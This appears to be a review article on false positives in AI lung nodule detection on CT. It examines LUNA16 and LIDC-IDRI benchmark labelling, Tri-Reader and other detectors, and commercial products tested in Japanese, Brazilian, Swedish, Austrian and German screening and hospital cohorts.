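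Attention takes a lot of computation because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of pieces. Cutting the 192 × 192 × 80 chunk from the RetinaNet example into cubes 16 voxels wide gives 720 pieces and about half a million pairs. At that voxel size, a 5 mm nodule is only about 7 voxels wide and would fill a small part of one piece. Cubes 8 voxels wide give 5,760 pieces and about 33 million pairs. Khan and colleagues note that transformers show promise but typically need larger datasets and more computing power, and that researchers have also combined attention with convolutional networks. The combination keeps the local filters, which need less computation, for small detail.

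Large pretrained 3D models have changed the first step, outlining the lungs, more than the search for nodules. Tushar and Lo did not have to build their own lung segmenter because they used VISTA3D, a general model that can segment 127 kinds of anatomical structure. They discard candidates outside the lung outline, so a nodule at the pleura is still lost if it falls outside the outline.

Their pipeline also differs from Gruetzemacher and colleagues' system, which applies its filters in strict sequence. It runs two RetinaNets, one with hard-negative mining and one without, and keeps any candidate that both detect. If only one detects it, two further networks estimate how likely it is to be cancer, and the pipeline keeps the candidate if their average reaches 0.10. The pipeline can still keep a candidate that fails this test if its average detection score is at least 0.20. Because there are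 several ways to keep a candidate, multiplying the sensitivities of the stages does not give the overall sensitivity, and one network's mistake does not always decide whether a candidate is kept.

Tushar and Lo compared the pipeline with a single RetinaNet trained only on LUNA16. They calculated the CPM from FROC curves. The candidate counts again include correct marks as well as false positives.

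| Test scans | CPM, single RetinaNet | CPM, Tri-Reader | Candidates per scan, single RetinaNet | Candidates per scan, Tri-Reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duke, public test set | 0.57 | 0.62 | 23.1 | 13.0 |
| Duke, private test set | 0.53 | 0.59 | 22.3 | 12.4 |
| China, five centres | 0.63 | 0.73 | 13.9 | 6.7 |
| Portugal, two centres | 0.51 | 0.47 | 19.3 | 11.3 |

The number of candidates fell by between 41% and 52%. It is hard to say how much of this comes from the design, because Tri-Reader's detectors had trained on four datasets, including other scans from the Duke programme, while the single RetinaNet had trained on one. The improvement on the Chinese scans is the most convincing because those scans were new to both systems. On the Portuguese scans, Tri-Reader produced fewer candidates but had a slightly lower CPM, though the confidence intervals overlap. Even the best result leaves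 nearly seven candidates per scan. That may be acceptable for helping annotators prepare training data, the pipeline's intended purpose, but it would be a lot for a radiologist reading screening scans.

Other recent work changes the input scan rather than the detector. Khan and colleagues adjust local contrast to even out differences between scanners, and report substantially fewer false positives than with the raw scans. *Can Unsupervised Methods Outperform Supervised Deep Learning When Ground Truth Is Sparse?* (2026) segments the vessels and airways, the oldest source of false marks, so that they no longer obscure small nodules. The paper calls this segmentation "nodule-aware" because it has to avoid removing a nodule along with the vessel it is attached to.

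Finished products still mistake vessels for nodules. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Differentiation of Malignant and Benign* lists vessels and image artefacts as the two main causes of false marks in one AI product. With another product, most of the false marks that radiologists accepted as nodules were vessels or findings around the bronchi.

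## What do benchmark scores show, and what do they leave out?

Researchers usually compare nodule detectors on public scans labelled by radiologists. The most widely used collection is LIDC-IDRI, which supplied the scans for the LUNA16 competition. A high LUNA16 score means a detector agrees well with one group of radiologists on one set of scans. Whether it also predicts few false marks in a screening programme depends on how the scans were chosen and what counted as a nodule.

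### The scans and their labels

*The Lung Image Database Consortium (LIDC) and Image Database Resource Initiative (IDRI)* (Armato, McLennan and colleagues, 2011) describes a collection of 1,018 chest CT scans built by seven American academic centres and eight imaging companies. The centres took the scans from their archives, and included both low-dose screening scans and ordinary diagnostic scans. They avoided scans that seemed, on a quick look, to contain more than about six nodules of 3 to 30 mm, but accepted scans with other lung disease or image artefacts if a radiologist could still judge the nodules.

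Four radiologists read each scan in two rounds. In the first, each worked alone and sorted the findings into nodules of at least 3 mm, nodules under 3 mm, and other abnormalities. In the second, each saw the other three readers' anonymized marks and made a final decision. The radiologists did not have to agree. Of the 2,669 lesions that at least one radiologist classified as a nodule of at least 3 mm, all four classified only 928 (34.7%) that way.

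For LUNA16, Setio and colleagues excluded scans with thick slices, uneven spacing or missing slices, which left 888 scans. The 1,186 reference nodules are those that at least three of the four readers marked as 3 mm or larger. Requiring only two readers would have given 1,602 nodules, and requiring only one would have given 2,290.

If the software marked an exempt finding, the mark counted as neither a correct detection nor a false positive. The exempt findings were 1,104 nodules that only one or two readers had marked, 11,509 annotations of nodules under 3 mm, and 19,004 annotations of other abnormalities.

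### The 2017 results

Teams could enter a complete detector or just a classifier for a supplied list of candidates. In the final results, published in 2017, the best of seven complete detectors had a CPM of 0.811, and the best of five classifiers had a CPM of 0.908.

Setio and colleagues then averaged the classifiers' scores in every possible combination. The best combination found 96.9% of the nodules at one false mark per scan and 95.8% at one false mark per two scans, with a CPM of 0.952. The often-repeated figure of over 95% sensitivity at under one false mark per scan comes from this result. Averaging helped most when very few false marks were allowed. At one false mark per eight scans, the best combination found 85.9% of the nodules, compared with 67.7% for the best single network.

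The organisers scored 26 combinations of the five networks on the same 888 scans, and the best combination used three networks. Choosing the best one after scoring them all inflates its score, though probably not by much, since averaging all five networks gave 0.939.

The competition did make comparisons much fairer. Developers had previously tested their systems on different parts of LIDC-IDRI, with different rules for which nodules counted. One 2013 system found 95.3% of nodules with 2.3 false marks per scan, while a 2014 system found 75% with 2.0. Nobody could tell from those figures which system was better, because the first was tested on 58 scans and the test counted any nodule that one reader had marked, while the second was tested on 108 scans and three readers had to agree on a nodule.

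### False marks that turned out to be nodules

The organisers also checked what the software's false marks were. The combined system made 222 of them at a setting of 0.25 false marks per scan. Research scientists removed the obvious errors, such as vessels and ribs, along with marks that were close to an annotated lesion but outside the permitted distance. Four expert readers then judged the remaining 127.

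At least one reader accepted 108 of these as nodules of 3 mm or more, and all four accepted 41. The original radiologists had missed them, even though four had read each scan twice. Setio and colleagues found that most were small or faint. Others were in scans with several nodules or were part of a larger abnormality.

The false-mark rate therefore depends on how many readers have to accept a mark before it stops being false:

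| Marks no longer counted as false | False marks left | Per scan |
|---|---|---|
| None (original labels) | 222 | 0.25 |
| Accepted by all four readers | 181 | 0.20 |
| Accepted by at least three | 153 | 0.17 |
| Accepted by at least two | 131 | 0.15 |
| Accepted by at least one | 114 | 0.13 |

The software's output is the same in every row. Under the competition's own three-reader rule, almost a third of the false marks were nodules.

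This recount may be somewhat generous, because the readers were judging spots that the software had already marked, and it is easier to accept a marked spot as a nodule than to find it unprompted. The organisers published the extra nodules as an update to the labels. The update adds only nodules that the software found and still omits any that both the software and the original readers missed, so it can only raise the software's measured sensitivity.

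### What strict agreement does to the numbers

Radiologists' scores also depend on who sets the reference standard. In *Assessment of radiologist performance in the detection of lung nodules*, researchers built reference standards from different groups of two or three radiologists and scored the remaining radiologists against them. The number of "true" nodules ranged from 15 to 89, depending on the group and how much agreement the researchers required. The radiologists' average sensitivity ranged from 51.0% to 83.2%, and their false positives ranged from 0.33 to 1.39 per case.

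Requiring more agreement before a finding counts as a nodule normally improves sensitivity but worsens the false-positive rate. The stricter rule removes doubtful nodules, which tend to be the hardest to find, so a smaller share of the remaining nodules is missed. Any mark on one of the removed nodules now counts as a false positive.

LUNA16 has only the first effect, because its rules don't count marks on the removed nodules as false positives. There are 1,104 removed nodules, or 1.2 per scan. If the rules did count these marks, a detector that marked half of the removed nodules would have 0.6 more false positives per scan, a large increase for a detector with a reported rate of one per scan.

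The other exempt findings are far more numerous. Each of the four readers could annotate a place only once, so the 30,513 annotations of tiny nodules and other abnormalities must cover at least 7,600 places. That averages more than eight places per scan where a mark does not count as a false positive, compared with 1.3 reference nodules per scan.

The exemption seems sensible for comparing algorithms. A mark on a scar or a 2 mm nodule does point to something real, and Setio and colleagues did not want the ranking to depend on disputes about what counts as a nodule. But a radiologist who uses the software has to look at each exempt mark too, so a LUNA16 rate of one false mark per scan could mean several unhelpful marks per scan in practice.

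A later competition used less selective labels. For *LNDb Challenge on automatic lung cancer patient management*, Pedrosa, Aresta and colleagues (2020) collected 294 scans from a hospital in Porto. One to three radiologists read each scan, and they did not review each other's marks afterward. All the entries used deep learning and came more than three years after the LUNA16 results. At one false mark per scan, the best sensitivity was below 40% for nodules marked by at least one reader and below 70% for those marked by at least two. The test scans were the same for both figures, so the gap comes from the reference standard.

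### Old hospital scans with public answers

LIDC-IDRI also represents screening poorly. Many of its scans were taken for medical reasons rather than for screening, and its nodules include metastases from other cancers. About two thirds of the scans (670 of 1,018) came from one manufacturer's machines. It is unclear whether these differences make the test easier or harder than screening. Selecting scans with few nodules may help the software, but Setio and colleagues found that even mild interstitial lung disease, which scars or inflames the tissue around the air sacs, can cause many false marks.

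A product can also get a respectable overall score while missing nearly all nodules of a rare type. Of the 1,186 reference nodules, 933 were solid and only 64 were purely hazy. One commercial product in the competition, designed for solid nodules, had a CPM of 0.715 overall but 0.033 on the purely hazy ones.

Another problem is that the answers are public. Teams that trained on LUNA16 had to use cross-validation. They trained on nine tenths of the scans, tested on the remaining tenth, and repeated this until every scan had been tested once. This stops a network from memorising the answers to its own test scans, but one team with excellent results had to withdraw because a bug had prevented its network from restarting properly between rounds. Developers can also still try many designs and keep the one that scores best on the full set. The training and test scans also come from the same hospitals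 and scanners.

The best classifier shows how hard it is to measure the effect of tuning. An earlier published version with the same basic design reached 84.8% sensitivity at one false mark per scan on the same 888 scans, while the competition entry reached 97.2%. Its developers had optimised it further on LUNA16, but the organisers had also replaced the candidate list with one that contained more of the nodules, and nobody has separated the effects of the two changes.

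Some evidence suggests that the high scores did not come mostly from tuning. Aidence, a Dutch company, trained its detector on scans from the National Lung Screening Trial and used LUNA16 only for testing. Its CPM was 0.807, almost the same as the winner's 0.811. So a detector could do well on LUNA16 without training on it, although Aidence's developers could still see the LUNA16 nodule annotations.

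The Porto competition hid its test answers and allowed one submission a day for ten days, which is a much better safeguard. But its low scores can't be attributed to this safeguard alone, because the labels were also less selective. Setio and colleagues called for further tests on completely independent scans.

### Results on newer scans

Tri-Reader, the annotation pipeline that Tushar and Lo released in January 2026, produced about half as many candidates per scan as a detector trained only on LUNA16, but its CPM on Duke's public test set was still only 0.62. The table gives each system's sensitivity at one false mark per scan on all four test sets.

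| Test scans | Scans | Nodules | Detector trained on LUNA16 | Tri-Reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duke, public | 198 | 294 | 61% | 68% |
| Duke, private | 419 | 651 | 53% | 60% |
| China, five centres | 2,032 | 2,032 | 66% | 80% |
| Portugal, two centres | 155 | 377 | 52% | 47% |

None of these figures is close to 96.9%. Tri-Reader's detection stage does much better on LUNA16, so a weaker system can't be the whole explanation. When Tushar and Lo chose the stage's score threshold, they measured a CPM of 0.78 on validation scans from LUNA16, 0.65 on those from Duke and 0.97 on simulated scans. The detectors had trained on data from all three sources, so unfamiliar scans probably don't explain the lower score at Duke. Much of the difference must come from the scans and labels themselves.

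Even the Duke labels may favour the software. Software and radiologists annotated these scans together, and Tushar and Lo cite the Duke dataset among those that used a detector like their baseline to propose labels. Nodules that such a detector tends to miss are therefore less likely to be in the reference standard. When every detection counts, whatever its score, both systems find about 96% of the reference nodules in the public Duke set. On the Portuguese scans, which only radiologists annotated, the baseline finds 85% and Tri-Reader 79%. The Portuguese nodules are also smaller on average, so the labels probably explain only part of the difference between the datasets.

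Detection rates also varied with reader agreement, though greater agreement did not always mean a higher rate. On the Portuguese scans, Tri-Reader found 129 of the 138 nodules (93%) that two or three readers had marked unanimously. In scans that only one radiologist had read, it found 136 of 206 (66%). But it found all 24 nodules on which two readers had disagreed.

The Portuguese labels could also affect the number of false marks. Tushar and Lo kept only nodules that appeared in both the radiologists' annotations and the original clinical report. Unless the scoring ignores the excluded nodules, a correct mark on a nodule missing from the report would count as false.

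The CPM is also a poor guide to how well software finds cancer, because missing a cancer lowers the score as much as missing a 4 mm benign nodule. Of the 294 nodules in the public Duke set, 167 were under 6 mm, below the size at which Lung-RADS normally recommends an early repeat scan, and only 33 were confirmed cancers. Tri-Reader found 30 of those 33 cancers and 63 of 69 in the private set, so it missed about one in eleven, even with 12 or 13 candidates per scan.

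### How a 2025 study got 0.3 false marks per scan

Mahajan and colleagues report a far better result for their 3D U-Net system, with 90% sensitivity at 0.3 false marks per scan. They call the system "multi-institutional validated", but all 491 test scans came from one cancer centre in India. They used the other public and private scans for training and tuning.

Patients at a cancer centre differ a lot from people who attend screening. The test scans contained 5,669 nodules, or 11.5 per scan, compared with 1.3 in LUNA16 and 1.5 in the public Duke set. More than half the patients (249) had over six nodules, which suggests many had metastases. This group had 92% of all the nodules, so the 90% sensitivity mostly reflects detection in people with widespread disease.

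It would be natural to suspect that so many nodules also kept the false marks down, since a doubtful spot in such a lung is more likely to be a nodule. The counts don't support this as the main explanation:

| Nodules in the scan | Scans | False marks | False marks per scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 to 6 | 152 | 24 | 0.16 |
| More than 6 | 249 | 124 | 0.50 |

The software made most of its false marks in the scans with the most nodules and, remarkably, none in the 90 scans without nodules. Mahajan and colleagues do not explain how they selected those 90 scans. If the patients had otherwise healthy lungs, there would have been few scars for the software to mistake for nodules, whereas long-term smokers who come for screening often have damaged lungs.

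The reference standard probably helped too. Radiologists at the same hospital labelled the test scans, and the study doesn't mention requiring several of them to agree. If one radiologist's label was enough, a mark on a doubtful nodule could count as a hit, where LUNA16 would have ignored it. The same hospital also supplied 176 of the training scans and 44 of the tuning scans. Different radiologists labelled those, but the network could still have learned characteristics of the hospital's scanners and its habits in deciding what to call a nodule. The developers also used the FROC curve to choose the classifier's threshold, and the curve they present for this is from the test scans. Choosing a threshold on test data tends to make the result look better than it would on new scans.

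The study's own validation results suggest that the test scans were easier. Of the 222 validation scans, 178 came from LUNA16.

| False marks per scan | Sensitivity, validation scans | Sensitivity, test scans |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 72% | 84% |
| 1/2 | 83% | 90% |
| 1 | 86% | 90% |

Developers tune their software on the validation scans, so it normally does at least as well on them as on the test scans, but here it did worse on the validation scans.

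Patients with only a few nodules are the most relevant to screening. The software found no nodules in 13 of the 401 patients who had them. Nine of the 13 had a single nodule, three had two and one had three. Among the 152 patients with one to six nodules, the software missed every nodule in about one patient in twelve.

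## How many false positives do commercial products produce in real populations?

Tests of commercial products on patients from ordinary hospitals and screening programmes have found between 0.1 and 8 false positives per scan. Much of this variation comes from differences in the patients and in how false positives were counted, though the products also differ.

### Routine hospital scans

*Diagnostic performance of commercial AI systems versus participating radiologists* (Watanabe, Morisaka and colleagues, 2026) compared two products sold in Japan with two board-certified radiologists on chest CT scans from 102 patients at a university hospital in Yamanashi. Two other radiologists checked what the first two and the software had marked, then set the reference standard of 353 nodules and larger masses.

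| | Sensitivity | False marks per scan | Share of marks that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist A | 90.4% | 1.61 | 66.0% |
| Radiologist B | 94.3% | 3.56 | 47.8% |
| Fujifilm software | 89.2% | 5.28 | 36.9% |
| Plusman software | 80.2% | 7.97 | 25.8% |

The Fujifilm software found only about four fewer nodules than radiologist A, but it made roughly 540 false marks, compared with the radiologist's 160. Common causes were bone, cartilage and forks in blood vessels. Forks had also caused false marks in earlier computer-aided detection (CAD) software. In one case the software marked the joint between a rib and the breastbone, and in another, fluid trapped between two lobes of the lung.

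Size limits explain part of the gap between the two products. The reference standard included solid nodules of at least 3 mm and hazy ones of at least 5 mm, which are the limits the Fujifilm software uses. The Plusman software marks nodules as small as 2 mm, so a correct mark on a 2.5 mm nodule counted as false. Watanabe and colleagues acknowledge that this put Plusman at a disadvantage, but they don't report how many of its false marks were nodules too small for the reference standard.

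These patients were very different from people who come for screening. All had confirmed or suspected lung cancer, including cancer that had spread from elsewhere, and their average age was almost 75. Six of them had 138 of the 353 nodules. The scans used a normal radiation dose and slices 5 mm thick, whereas screening scans usually have slices of about 1 mm. The radiologists also had instructions to mark every nodule above the size limit, whether or not it mattered for treatment, so they may have made more false marks than in everyday reports.

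A second comparison in routine practice produced much lower rates. Jöbstl, Luger and colleagues (2026), in *Lung nodule detection and potential impact on guideline-based management*, ran three products on 740 scans from a hospital in Innsbruck. About 70% of the patients had a history of cancer. A radiologist sorted each mark between 5 and 30 mm into one of three groups.

| Product | Actionable nodules | Clearly benign nodules | Wrong marks | Wrong marks per scan |
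|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Rad Companion (Siemens) | 375 | 662 | 303 | 0.4 |
| ADVANCE Chest CT (contextflow) | 341 | 355 | 365 | 0.5 |
| Veolity LungCAD (MeVis) | 373 | 439 | 730 | 1.0 |

The wrong marks included a nipple, part of a rib and a tracheostomy tube. Veolity marked a vessel as a nodule in 18.4% of the scans, compared with 5.5% for AI-Rad Companion and 3.8% for contextflow's product. All three products processed the same scans under the same rules, so these differences are better evidence about the software than a comparison across hospitals would be.

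The rate depends on what counts as an error. In their abstract, Jöbstl and colleagues also count clearly benign nodules, such as calcified ones and lymph nodes, as wrong findings. That raises AI-Rad Companion's rate from 0.4 to 1.3 per scan and gives contextflow's product the lowest rate, at about 1.0. The study has no independent reading of all 740 scans, so it cannot show how many nodules all three products missed.

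### The Fujifilm software on Japanese screening scans

*External validation of the performance of commercially available deep-learning-based lung nodule detection* (Fukumoto, Yamashita and colleagues, 2024) reported that the Fujifilm software made 7.0 false marks per scan on LDCT, with a sensitivity of 96.0% for nodules. Only 24.2% of its marks were correct. Watanabe and colleagues cite this test as showing a low false-positive rate on thin-slice screening scans, but the rate was higher than in their own test.

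The software's rate of 7.0 false marks per scan was in line with the 5.9 and 7.3 its developers had reported on two public datasets, so it was not obviously failing on unfamiliar scans. Most of these scans had 1 mm slices, although the manufacturer recommends 5 mm, but the difference doesn't seem to have pushed the rate far from the developers' range.

Of the software's 300 false marks, 216 were at the fissures between the lobes, where small lymph nodes are common. Another 79 were next to vessels and included tiny plugs of mucus. The other five were on joints or bone spurs. The reference standard included only nodules larger than 4 mm, but the software marks solid nodules from 3 mm, and users cannot change that limit. Fukumoto and colleagues therefore thought that many of the false marks were real but irrelevant small nodules. They concluded that the software might not reduce the reading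 burden.

The study's main weakness is its choice of patients. Of the 10,217 people who had attended the screening programme, it tested the software only on the 43 who had a suspicious scan and a confirmed lung cancer, all but one of them men. The software found 40 of the 43 cancers. But the study included no one without cancer, a group that made up more than 99% of the people screened, so it cannot give a rate of false-positive screens.

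### The Brazilian programme

dos Santos, Teles and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in a Brazilian lung cancer screening program*, tested software on nearly everyone in a programme. Their 779 scans came from heavy smokers and former smokers aged 55 to 74, whom a hospital in São Paulo had screened in 2013 and 2014. Two thoracic radiologists, who could not see the software's results, agreed on a Lung-RADS category for each scan, and the software assigned its own. The paper does not say whether the software is on sale, and one of its authors, from the company Intellogic, had earlier published the design of the network.

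This study counted scans instead of marks. The radiologists rated 147 scans (18.9%) as positive, meaning category 3 or 4, and the software rated 272 (34.9%) positive. It flagged 136 of the 632 scans that the radiologists considered negative, a specificity of 78.5%. Its sensitivity was 92.5%, and half of the scans it flagged were positive according to the radiologists.

The published cross-table shows where the extra flags came from:

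| Radiologists' category | Scans | Flagged by the software | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no nodules, or only definitely benign ones) | 209 | 10 | 5% |
| 2 (nodules too small or benign-looking for an early repeat scan) | 423 | 126 | 30% |
| 3 | 95 | 85 | 89% |
| 4 | 52 | 51 | 98% |

Of the 136 false flags, 126 were on scans in category 2. In most of these, the software and the radiologists probably agreed that there was a nodule but disagreed about its size or type, although the table doesn't show whether they were looking at the same nodule. Measurement errors may have contributed. The software poorly outlined 11% of the nodules larger than 6 mm that it found, and most of these were solid and near the lining of the lung. Better detection of vessels would prevent few false flags caused by disagreements about size or type.

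dos Santos and colleagues also write that the software missed no scan in category 4, but their table contains a 4B scan that it rated as category 1. The lesion turned out to be harmless as far as anyone could tell. A PET/CT scan found nothing abnormal, and the lesion had not changed after 12 months.

Nine people in the programme had lung cancer, and the software flagged all nine. If every flag had led to an early repeat scan or further tests, 263 of the 770 people without a cancer diagnosis (34%) would have had a false-positive screen. The radiologists' ratings would have given 138 (18%). If nobody had checked its ratings, the software would have nearly doubled the number of false-positive screens without finding another cancer.

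### Stockholm PLUS

*The Stockholm Pilot study for Lung cancer Screening (Stockholm PLUS)* (Grundberg, Kalinowska and colleagues, 2026) describes Sweden's first lung cancer screening study. Between 2022 and 2024, 990 women aged 54 to 74 had a low-dose CT scan. All had smoked for at least 25 years and either still smoked or had quit within the past ten years. Two radiologists read each scan, and Siemens' AI-Rad Companion also processed it.

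The radiologists rated 783 scans as negative, 152 as intermediate (a nodule from 6 to under 8 mm, with a repeat scan in 6 to 12 months) and 55 as positive (8 mm or more, with referral). The software missed the nodule in 23 of the 207 intermediate or positive cases and put another six in too low a category, so its sensitivity was 86%. None of the cancers treated by April 2025 was among these 29 cases.

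The software correctly cleared 489 scans. Grundberg and colleagues present this as a possible 49% cut in the radiologists' workload and do not give a specificity, but their numbers allow an estimate:

783 negative scans − 489 cleared = 294 flagged

The software flagged about 37% of the scans that the radiologists considered negative. The exact number could be slightly lower because the researchers ignored earlier diagnoses when judging the software. A 7 mm nodule that doctors already knew to be benign therefore counted as intermediate, which moved the scan out of the negative group even if the woman's own result was negative. However, the reported sensitivity of 86% is consistent with at most about seven such scans, so the software must have flagged at least 287 negative scans.

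The paper does not break down these flags, but many were probably on real nodules. The radiologists could call a scan negative because a nodule was calcified, flat, or clearly a scar or an infection, whatever its size. The software's category depended only on the diameter it measured. The researchers used the software's longest three-dimensional diameter, which can exceed the longest diameter a radiologist finds on the available planes. A nodule measuring 5.5 mm by hand and 6.1 mm by software would be flagged.

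Both radiologists could see the software's report while reading, so the reference standard was not independent of it. If they accepted marks they would otherwise have ignored, or relied on the software's measurements, the agreement looks better than it would with separate readings. The 294 flags are cases where the radiologists called the scan negative even with the report available.

By April 2025, 15 of the women had a lung cancer diagnosis. The radiologists had called back or referred 192 of the other 975 (20%) after the first scan, though some were still in follow-up and may turn out to have cancer. Acting on the software's ratings alone would have meant calling back at least 457 of the 975 (47%).

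### Why rates should differ between populations

The most obvious reason is that tuberculosis and some fungal infections leave granulomas after they heal. These granulomas raise the number of false-positive screens more than the number of false marks. Dos Santos and colleagues note that such disease is more common in Brazil than in the LUNA16 population, and more than half of their scans were in category 2. In one case, the software gave a 4B rating to active tuberculosis. That counts as a false positive for cancer, but the patient was ill and improved with treatment.

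The effect of tuberculosis is hard to see in programme statistics. *Effects of low dose computed tomography (LDCT) on lung cancer screening*, a systematic review, compares the first round of screening in regions with high and low rates of tuberculosis. These results come from radiologists, not software. Four of the studies used the same limit of 4 mm:

| Study | Tuberculosis common? | People screened | False positives, share of people screened |
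|---|---|---|---|
| CLUS | Yes | 3,512 | 21.3% |
| Taichung cohort | Yes | 3,339 | 37.3% |
| NLST | No | 26,309 | 26.3% |
| ITALUNG | No | 1,406 | 29.0% |

Taichung has the highest rate and CLUS the lowest, although tuberculosis is common in both regions. Local reading habits may matter as much as old infections, or radiologists who often see typical granulomas may have learned to dismiss them. Software trained elsewhere might not dismiss them, but none of these studies tested the same product both where granulomas are common and where they are less common.

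Emphysema and fibrosis should affect false marks. Fibrosis leaves scars, a familiar cause of false marks. Emphysema destroys the walls between air sacs and leaves dark holes, and a strand of tissue between two holes could look like an isolated spot on a few slices. Both conditions are common in long-term smokers, yet the Japanese, Brazilian and Swedish papers give no separate rates for people who have them. Watanabe and colleagues recorded chronic lung disease in 20 of their 102 patients, but they analysed why readers and software missed nodules, not why they marked false ones.

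The evidence also leaves out people who have never smoked, because the screening programmes in Japan, Brazil and Stockholm all selected participants by smoking history. Lung cancer in never-smokers often appears as a subsolid nodule, which looks like a faint, hazy spot on the scan, so software for this group has to be sensitive to such spots. Most of them are not cancer, and a product that finds more of them will probably cause more repeat scans. Software that does not flag them would have fewer false positives but could miss the cancers that a programme for never-smokers is meant to find.

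Some evidence comes from health check-ups, where participants are not necessarily heavy smokers. In *AI‐Enhanced CAD in Low‐Dose CT* (2024), Wu and Wu summarise a study of 23,336 people screened at a hospital in western China. Readings with software produced higher rates of both positive screens and detected cancers than manual readings. The increase in positive screens alone does not show how many of the extra positives were false.

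Data on women are also scarce. Grundberg and colleagues studied women because most screening trials had enrolled mainly men. The software they used flagged many more negative scans than the Brazilian software did, but this isn't evidence of an effect of sex, because the products, categories and countries also differed. A useful comparison would run one product on men and women in the same programme and report the results for each sex.

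Finally, populations differ in how many nodules they have. In *The Smokers Health Multiple ACtions (SMAC-1) Trial*, 31.2% of 1,112 participants had at least one nodule, for a total of 539. In HANSE, a German screening trial, 765 of 946 participants (81%) had at least one, for a total of 3,345. The difference may come partly from how carefully the radiologists recorded tiny nodules, since the smallest in HANSE was only 0.3 mm³.

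The number of nodules per person affects how likely a mark is to be correct, even if the software performs identically. Suppose a product finds 90% of nodules and makes one false mark per scan. With HANSE's 3.5 nodules per person, it would make about 3.2 correct marks per scan, so 76% of its marks would be correct. With SMAC-1's 0.48 nodules per person, only 30% would be correct, so a radiologist would dismiss most marks and might reasonably start to check them less carefully.

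### Why false marks per scan cannot be compared between studies

The German figures come from Kondrashova, Klimeš and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of AI software tools for automated detection, quantification and categorization*. They ran a Siemens prototype and Aview, a commercial product from the Korean company Coreline Soft, on the 946 HANSE scans. They then scored the same output with three size limits.

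| Smallest nodule counted | Aview, false marks per scan | Aview, correct marks | Siemens prototype, false marks per scan | Siemens prototype, correct marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any size | 0.33 | 87% | 0.57 | 74% |
| 34 mm³ (about 4 mm) | 0.22 | 83% | 0.49 | 63% |
| 113 mm³ (about 6 mm) | 0.11 | 69% | 0.32 | 40% |

When evaluators raise the minimum nodule size, Aview's rate of false marks falls by two thirds, but the share of its marks that are correct also falls. This is because most of the real nodules were tiny, while many of the false marks were large. Of the prototype's marks, 57% of the false ones were at least 113 mm³, compared with 13% of the correct ones. Leaving out small nodules doesn't remove large false marks, such as those on a patch of pneumonia or a bony outgrowth from the spine.

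Aview's lead over the prototype is also unreliable. In the trial, the radiologist read each scan, then accepted or rejected Aview's marks, and the result became the reference standard. A small nodule that the radiologist overlooked could enter the standard if Aview had marked it, but if only the prototype had marked it, the mark counted as a false positive.

*Identifying a Critical Blind Spot* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the lowest false-positive rates. The researchers tested two commercial systems, from United Imaging and GE, on LDCT scans from 150 people at two Chinese centres. The systems made 15 and 21 false marks in total, or 0.10 and 0.14 per scan. The patients were young for screening, with an average age of about 48, and the researchers had excluded anyone with diffuse lung disease, earlier lung cancer or poor images. They also counted a mark as false only if it was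 on something other than a nodule, such as a vessel or scar, so extra marks on harmless 3 mm nodules were not counted as false positives.

The Japanese screening scans show how large this effect can be. If Fukumoto and colleagues had not counted the marks at the fissures and next to vessels as false positives, only the five marks on joints and bone would have remained among the 43 patients, a rate of 0.12 per scan instead of 7.0. Excluding all of those marks would go too far, because some may not have been nodules at all, but the true rate of plain errors must lie between the two figures.

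Some software also limits how many marks it reports. In *Automated detection of lung nodules and coronary artery calcium using artificial intelligence* (2021), Chamberlin, Kocher and colleagues, some of whom worked for Siemens, tested a prototype of AI-Rad Companion on 117 American screening patients. They set it to ignore nodules of 6 mm or less and to report only the five largest findings. With these settings, it made 0.48 false marks per scan.

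| Test | Product | What evaluators counted | False marks per scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, screening | United Imaging; GE | Only marks on something other than a nodule | 0.10; 0.14 |
| Germany, screening | Aview | Nodules of any size, with a standard made with Aview's help | 0.33 |
| Austria, hospital | Siemens; contextflow; MeVis | Marks of 5 to 30 mm, benign nodules not counted as errors | 0.4; 0.5; 1.0 |
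| United States, screening | Siemens prototype | Nodules over 6 mm, five largest only | 0.48 |
| Japan, hospital | Fujifilm; Plusman | Solid nodules from 3 mm, hazy ones from 5 mm | 5.28; 7.97 |
| Japan, screening | Fujifilm | Nodules over 4 mm, smaller ones counted as errors | 7.0 |

Ranking the products by the last column would be a mistake. The Fujifilm software may well make more plain errors than the others, but these tests can't show it.

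Average numbers of false marks per scan also can't be compared directly with the Brazilian and Swedish results, which count flagged scans. If false marks fell on scans at random, with an average of m per scan, the share of scans with at least one would be 1 − e^(−m). An average of 0.5 would then affect 39% of scans, and an average of 7 would affect nearly all of them. In practice, false marks tend to cluster in damaged lungs, so fewer scans are affected. Still, software with a seemingly low rate can flag a large minority of healthy people if the marks are big enough to count as actionable.

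*A Systematic Review of AI Performance in Lung Cancer Detection* (2025) did not pool results because the studies were too different. Some tested software only on scans with nodules, which makes specificity impossible to calculate, and some counted results per scan and others per nodule. Most of the scans were not low-dose. Another review, *Software using artificial intelligence for nodule and cancer detection*, was limited to screening. It found 11 studies of six products, and all the studies had a high risk of bias.

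## How do errors depend on the nodule and the scan?

A product's overall error rate averages results from very different nodules and scans. Software that finds nearly every large solid nodule may still miss tumours inside the airways, and changing one scanner setting can alter the nodule size it measures.

### Nodule size

Larger nodules are usually easier to find. *MLND-IU* (2026) describes a detector that found 25 of 28 nodules under 3 mm, 55 of 58 from 3 to 5 mm, and all 66 over 10 mm in LIDC-IDRI scans. In *Deep learning-based detection and classification of airway nodules on CT*, Liu, Yi and colleagues (2026) tested another detector on 738 nodules inside the airways, which are harder to find. The table lists these results alongside the false marks that two products made in the German HANSE trial, calculated by subtracting the rates at the trial's three size limits from one another.

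| Size | Sensitivity, LIDC-IDRI nodules | Sensitivity, airway nodules | False marks per scan, Aview | False marks per scan, Siemens prototype |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 4 mm | 89% (under 3 mm) | 68% | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| 4 to 6 mm | 95% (3 to 5 mm) | 68% | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| 6 to 10 mm | None tested | 69% (6 to 8 mm) | 0.11 (6 mm or more) | 0.32 (6 mm or more) |
| Over 10 mm | 100% | 77% (8 mm or more) | Included above | Included above |

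The LIDC-IDRI test had no nodules between 5 and 10 mm, the range where most decisions about early repeat scans fall. Its result for the smallest nodules is also imprecise, with a confidence interval from 73% to 96%. In the Stockholm screening study, the software missed about one in nine nodules 6 mm or larger.

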